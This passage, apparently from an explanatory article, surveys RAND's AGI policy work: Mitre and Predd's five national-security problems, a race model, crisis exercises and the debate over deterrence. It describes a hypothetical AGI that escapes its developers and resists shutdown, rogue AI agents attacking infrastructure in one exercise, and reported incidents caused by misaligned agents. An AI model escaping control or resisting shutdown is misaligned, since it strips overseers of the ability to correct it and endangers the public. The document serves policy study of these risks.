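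In the fourth, the AGI itself is the actor. Mitre asked the senators to consider a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control and operates across the internet. It might be "misaligned", acting in ways its designers or operators did not intend, and cause harm that nobody planned. In the extreme case it would resist being turned off. A system pursuing almost any goal is less likely to achieve it once it is shut down, so this resistance would not require malice or a survival instinct.

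The last problem, instability, could arise before anyone has built AGI. If a government believes, even wrongly, that a rival is close to a decisive weapon, it has a reason to act first, by sabotage or force, while it still can. Mitre compared the situation to the nuclear arms race and said that perceptions of what AGI can do might matter as much as the technology.

### Why easing one problem can worsen another

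Mitre emphasized in the June talk that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. This is clearest in a race, where a country that speeds up its research to avoid facing a rival's wonder weapon has less time to make its own systems controllable and gives the rival a reason to speed up too.

Three of Predd's colleagues at the center turned this into a formal model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a payoff B. AGI developed under the accelerated strategy is riskier.

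Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Let A be 10 and B be 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Suppose hastily built AGI also lowers each country's payoff by 2, whoever builds it. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
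| **Choose baseline** | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| **Accelerate** | 6.8 | 4.0 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 4 instead of the 6 each would have had by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentive to race will persist until countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. When the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation is more stable.

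The model leaves out an important part of Mitre's fifth problem. In the model, both countries have the same information and the same beliefs about the benefits and risks, so neither can misjudge how close the other is. A real race could be more dangerous than the table implies because governments can make that mistake, or less dangerous if a government overestimates the risks and holds back.

Other conflicts arise without a race. Making powerful AI widely available would help a country's army and industry adopt it, which addresses the second problem, but would also give access to more people who want to do harm. Strict access controls would have the opposite effects.

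Mitre proposed using the five problems as a checklist for judging strategies, and suggested applying it to the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was then preparing. For example, a strategy of staying ahead of China at any cost would address the first problem and perhaps the second, but the checklist would require a reviewer to ask what it does about loss of control and about a frightened rival. The checklist doesn't assign probabilities or weights, so two officials could agree on every entry and still choose opposite strategies because they fear different things.

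### From the paper to Congress

Mitre testified on March 25, 2025, before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He noted in a footnote that his testimony drew on a paper he had drafted with Predd. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND was telling lawmakers to prepare for "wonder weapons" in cyberspace, and its article began with the first of the five problems.

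Mitre (2025) also gave the government three recommendations in a video that RAND published with the testimony. Officials should learn what current AI can do, which is harder than usual because private companies are developing it. They should look for military uses by giving operators enough computing power and letting them experiment. They should also plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese breakthrough.

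*Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper from March 2025, cites Mitre and Predd's paper. On May 28, the two discussed their paper at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. They were joined by two colleagues from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, founding director Jeff Alstott and engineer Casey Dugan. The citation and the event are evidence that the paper drew attention within a few months of publication, but they do not connect it to any decision by Congress or the Pentagon.

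### Planning for something that may not arrive

The initiative's premise is that AI able to match or exceed human capabilities is "a technically credible possibility". Mitre and Predd accept that the timing, technical route and consequences are uncertain, and add that the threshold for AGI may be impossible to identify even in retrospect.

The obvious objection is that AGI may not come soon, or at all. Adam Segal, who directs the technology policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes this point about superintelligence, a more advanced AI that would surpass humans in every field. Many leaders of AI companies expect it within three to five years because they believe larger models and more data will keep producing better results. But Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence "is not a given", and other researchers are more skeptical. Progress will require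 new kinds of models and breakthroughs, and unexpected bottlenecks could slow it. If they do, a government that organizes its strategy around AGI could prepare for the wrong future.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy and a member of RAND's board, has a different concern. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discussed how slowly the national security establishment adapts and the danger of relying on a future "messianic" AGI. On this view, focusing on AGI can become an excuse to neglect existing AI. Mitre's recommendation that operators start experimenting now partly addresses this concern.

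Mitre and Predd answer doubts about timing without relying on a forecast. They argue that assuming AGI will not happen carries an unacceptable risk of being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives", if it ever does. In other words, being unprepared would be so harmful that even a modest chance of AGI justifies planning for it. Chorev and Predd later argued similarly from history that national security leaders rarely choose their crises (*America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, 2025).

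Forecasts of AGI vary widely, so an argument that avoids them has an advantage. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judged it plausible in a RAND report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, that AGI would emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Less than a year later, Croxton (2026) reported in the Defense One article *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Croxton's report weakens the objection that AGI is too remote to plan for, but the uncertainty Segal describes remains.

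The reply is convincing for cheap preparations, such as writing a plan for a loss of control or hiring officials who understand the technology, because these would be useful even if AI stops well short of AGI. It is much less convincing for expensive measures, because the right amount to spend depends on whether "credible" means a probability of 5 percent or 50 percent. Planning can also do harm if perceptions drive instability, because a government that openly prepares for a decisive AI weapon may convince its rivals that one is near.

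A longer RAND strategy paper from 2026 addresses cost more directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized it in a newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). Its strategy, "Freedom of Action", recommends investing in ways to keep several options open because nobody yet knows which will be best. One of its five main uncertainties is whether a single country can gain a decisive lead. If it can, and the United States could hold that lead, acting alone might make sense. If AI spreads too easily for that, no country could use it to dictate terms to the rest. Other uncertainties include how close the danger is and whether countries can cooperate to restrain development. Clark concluded that following this advice would be expensive, so the case for planning cannot rest only on its being cheap.

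### Who pays for the work

RAND pays for the center from its operating income and philanthropic gifts, so no government client commissions the center's studies. Abraham and colleagues name seven donors that made or recommended gifts to fund their report: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy. The division's longer list includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in late 2025.

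In October 2023, two months before the initiative began, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny divided the money among several projects, including a training program in technology policy and a new center on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The timing alone does not show that any of it paid for the AGI work. Open Philanthropy says Matheny allocated a later gift of $6 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center, where the initiative was based, but it is unclear how much of that reached the initiative.

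Philanthropy provided about 19 percent of RAND's revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports $59.2 million from contributions and $32.2 million from foundations, out of $469.7 million in total. Most of the rest came from US government agencies, so the center's dependence on gifts is unusual at RAND. The published figures do not show the size of the center's budget.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that donors and grantors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". RAND also puts its research publications through a quality review, and one of the two reviewers of the race model was an economist from Northwestern University. These safeguards apply to researchers' conclusions and leave open how donors affect the choice of subject, which matters here because Open Philanthropy made both gifts under a program on potential risks from advanced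 AI. A donor who already considers AGI a serious danger can have a large effect by paying for more people to study it. That possibility is not evidence against the five problems, but it means the amount of AGI research at RAND is little indication of how likely AGI is.

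## What has Predd argued about AGI since the paper with Mitre?

Since the February 2025 paper, Predd has written mainly about how governments can prepare for AGI even though nobody knows when it will come or what it will do. This work, most of it written with coauthors from RAND, includes an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, two reports on crisis exercises and a paper on the debate over strategy. Predd alone wrote a 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*, which calls for contingency plans.

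### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd opened their July 2025 essay, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, with examples of presidents who lost control of their agendas. George W. Bush meant to reduce US commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was withdrawing from the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew the United States back in. Joe Biden wanted a predictable relationship with Russia so he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, they wrote, policymakers could have foreseen many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for how badly they might play out. They expected AI to be even more disruptive, possibly within the decade.

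Despite the title, Chorev and Predd did not predict the worst outcome. They wrote that nobody can be certain how AI will develop. They wanted even leaders who expect little from it to be ready to change their plans. They argued that Washington should work out in advance what tradeoffs and geopolitical shifts it might face, and take practical steps now that reduce risk and make the country more competitive. They added that some measures that seem unnecessary or infeasible today will look obvious in hindsight.

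Reducing risk and competing harder can conflict, as in the race that Mitre described. The historical examples are also limited because Chorev and Predd chose crises that happened. A fair test would include foreseeable crises that never came, because preparing for those also takes money and attention. Their cases show that being caught by surprise is harmful, but not which of the many possible AI crises deserves a plan.

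### Competition and cooperation with China

In September 2025 Predd discussed US-China relations in a podcast interview, The Trajectory's *RAND’s Joel Predd* (2025). According to the show's summary, Predd advised leaders to assume that AGI will transform the world if it arrives, and warned that AI is advancing faster than governments' capacity to govern it. The episode belongs to a series on how the two countries might cooperate on AGI and avoid an arms race, but the summary includes no specific proposal from Predd on China.

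The collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues came out the same month. In their introduction, Predd and the other editors focused on the contributors' disagreements. Sarah Kreps thought the main danger was a long period before AGI in which rivals cannot tell how far along each other are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thought speed itself was the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety.

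The editors did not choose between them, but wrote that the answer probably depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure also makes openness less likely. The second point is a serious problem for Kreps, because countries in a race have good reason to hide their progress.

Another contributor, James Fearon, challenged the "wonder weapon" problem from Predd's paper with Mitre. Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear rival in one strike, because no one could test such a strike realistically and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. The editors called Fearon's paper "a powerful work of strategic sobriety". Like Mitre in the Senate testimony, Karl Mueller warned that a false belief in a wonder weapon could still provoke an attack.

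### Two moonshots

A Day After AGI exercise is a two-hour policy game for 10 to 16 players. In the usual version, they act as the president's senior national security officials, 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and a facilitator in the role of national security advisor leads a discussion of what to recommend to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. RAND kept the format short so that many different groups could play, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

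Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on six runs of one such crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

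In both turns, players must judge a technical claim they cannot easily check. China's deadline might be realistic or a boast, and a company seeking public help has an interest in calling its system AGI. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to have a framework for working with AI companies. They also debated what was holding the companies back. Many favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

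Much of the players' advice depended on their beliefs about first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for whoever develops a technology first. Players who expected AGI to bring such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously players took options that would help US developers but could destabilize relations with China.

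Players also differed on how much danger AI posed to humanity. Those who considered falling behind China the greater threat recommended countering China's progress or accelerating their own country's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Someone who thinks that AGI brings a permanent lead, and also that it might escape control, has reason both to hurry and to slow down. The right advice depends on whether falling behind or losing control is the larger danger, which people cannot measure in a two-hour discussion.

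### When the attacker is unknown

Predd also co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, which covers four runs of a game about a different crisis. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, the players do not know who is responsible, and each possible culprit would require a different policy toward China. A week after the attack, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

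| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China while working closely with it, so they wanted a faster way to trace attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" measures, such as stronger defenses for critical infrastructure, that would help whoever the attacker was. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, researchers at Predd's center have similarly concluded from several lines of work that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it begins.

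This scenario shows a problem with relying on crisis plans. Smith and colleagues, citing *Riding the Coming Wave*, expected US policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to specific incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with them mostly in advance. But players warned that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as they did in the scenario. A plan that starts after such an attack would be too late, so the useful work would be preventing one and building systems that can keep running without the compromised networks.

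### What the exercises cannot establish

The researchers invented these crises, so the exercises give no evidence of how likely such crises are. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

The games also cannot show whether a recommendation would work. All the players advise the US president, so nobody makes decisions for Beijing or the company, and RAND writes the second turn before play begins. In the Mosaic game, the staff at least projected the consequences of the players' choices.

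The connection between beliefs and advice in Two Moonshots may not be causal, because players brought their beliefs with them. Someone who already distrusts China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favor an aggressive policy. Changing that person's belief about first-mover advantage might then leave their advice unchanged. RAND could test this by telling some groups that a lead in AGI would last and others that it would not, then comparing their recommendations.

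The mix of players also matters. Smith and colleagues' figures for the Robot Insurgency runs add up to 50 places, 33 of them filled by analysts from RAND and other organizations. One run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another included only one official. Such groups can identify problems that the government has overlooked, but they are a poor guide to what a real cabinet would decide.

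RAND has continued the series with other lead authors. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios around the time of the first report. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, in which players repeatedly warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. More runs make recurring concerns easier to spot, but the players are still responding to crises that RAND designed.

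### Common ground

People in the wider debate have the same disagreement as the players. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) describes one camp that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and another that sees it as a threat to human existence. Yuan, a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, was introducing a Chinese translation of a paper that Predd and four colleagues had published three weeks earlier.

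In that paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, wanted to turn a polarized argument into work on concrete strategies. By Yuan's account, they see the central challenge as preserving humanity's ability to direct its own future. They argue that humanity can realize the benefits of AI only if two conditions hold:

- People can live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, or real influence over their own future.
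- A global security architecture keeps relations among competing actors stable enough for anyone to build such a setting.

Predd and colleagues call these prerequisites interdependent. A government that expects an attack is unlikely to delay a useful military system while engineers make it safer, and an agreement between governments is of little use if they have lost control of the AI systems it covers. If this is right, each camp has a reason to take the other's concerns seriously. People who want rapid progress need humans to remain able to benefit from it, and people who fear AI need rivals to be secure enough to act cautiously.

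The paper also says that the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ...". Yuan considered this the paper's most striking feature. It is more specific about cooperation with China than the summary of Predd's podcast interview, and the shared interest requires neither trust nor similar political values.

But the shared interest does not always favor cooperation. If the first country to build AGI gains a permanent lead, US and Chinese officials may each see the other's victory as the kind of future they must avoid, which would give both a reason to race. The argument for cooperation works only if the two governments doubt that any lead would be permanent, or fear losing control to AI more than losing to each other. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about these same two points.

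### Sabotage or resilience

The two prerequisites describe what a strategy should achieve, and other researchers disagree about how to achieve it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, a country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or physically damaging a data center.

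The case for MAIM is that it does not depend on trust. A rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether the rival controls it or loses control of it, so other countries have a reason to intervene. If every government understands this, none should attempt a monopoly.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarizes their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. They also argued that there is no clear threshold for when to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They warned that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could set off a conflict.

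The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a rival's whole AI industry. Corrupting a single training run would take much less effort but might delay the rival only briefly. The lack of a clear threshold is harder to answer, because players in Two Moonshots had to decide whether to believe a US company's claim to have reached AGI, and a secret foreign program would be harder to judge.

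In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer resilience to trying to win the AGI race or slow progress. They think expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. Their remedy draws on the Cold War, when, as Mazarr notes, the certainty of retaliation made striking first pointless. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would similarly make its AI industry harder to disable and would develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons.

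Such a strategy threatens no one's AI program, so it gives rivals less reason to strike first. But the defenses must keep up, and if a breakthrough produced a decisive weapon within weeks, there might be no time to develop a counter. The strategy also doesn't slow AI progress, so it does little to stop a hurried developer from losing control of its own system, a danger that MAIM is at least meant to address.

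Much therefore depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, because progress would be uneven across fields and people would still need time to test discoveries and manufacture products. In that case, no single moment would justify a preventive attack, and countries would have time to adapt. Mazarr proposes adding a mutual promise not to attack the other side's AI programs. Hendrycks and coauthors take the possibility of a sudden leap much more seriously. If they are right, a strategy built on gradual adaptation could fail when it is most needed.

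The value of a small lead also affects whether a country can safely slow down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States can. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage of several years, but leads in research by only a few months. Slowing research would use up some of the research lead and keep the computing lead. This is less reassuring if a few months could be decisive, as with a wonder weapon.

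Predd's March 2026 paper is closer to AGI Rideout than to MAIM, because it treats stability as a way to keep options open. Its first prerequisite goes further than a military balance, since two well-defended countries could be at peace while people in both lost their influence over decisions to AI. RAND's September 2026 strategy for superintelligence also calls for a human-AI ecosystem and a security architecture, but Clark's summary names no authors, so the strategy may not represent Predd's views.

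### The case for preparation in late 2026

Events in autumn 2026 made the case for early preparation stronger and more urgent. Croxton reported in November that AI was by then speeding up AI research, which could create a runaway loop. In a debate that month (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent and Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent. Both agreed that society needs a workable plan, much as Chorev and Predd had argued that preparation makes sense for optimists and skeptics alike. Parrack notes that several technology leaders called for slower development after misaligned AI agents caused real incidents. But if Kokotajlo is right to expect superintelligence in 2027, preparations that take years, such as rebuilding infrastructure, may come too late, and the priority should be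 measures that governments can finish in months. The US-China talks on AI that autumn could help with one such measure, agreeing in advance whom to call and what information to share. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, containing the rogue agents required Chinese cooperation within days, which the two governments are much more likely to manage with such an agreement in place.
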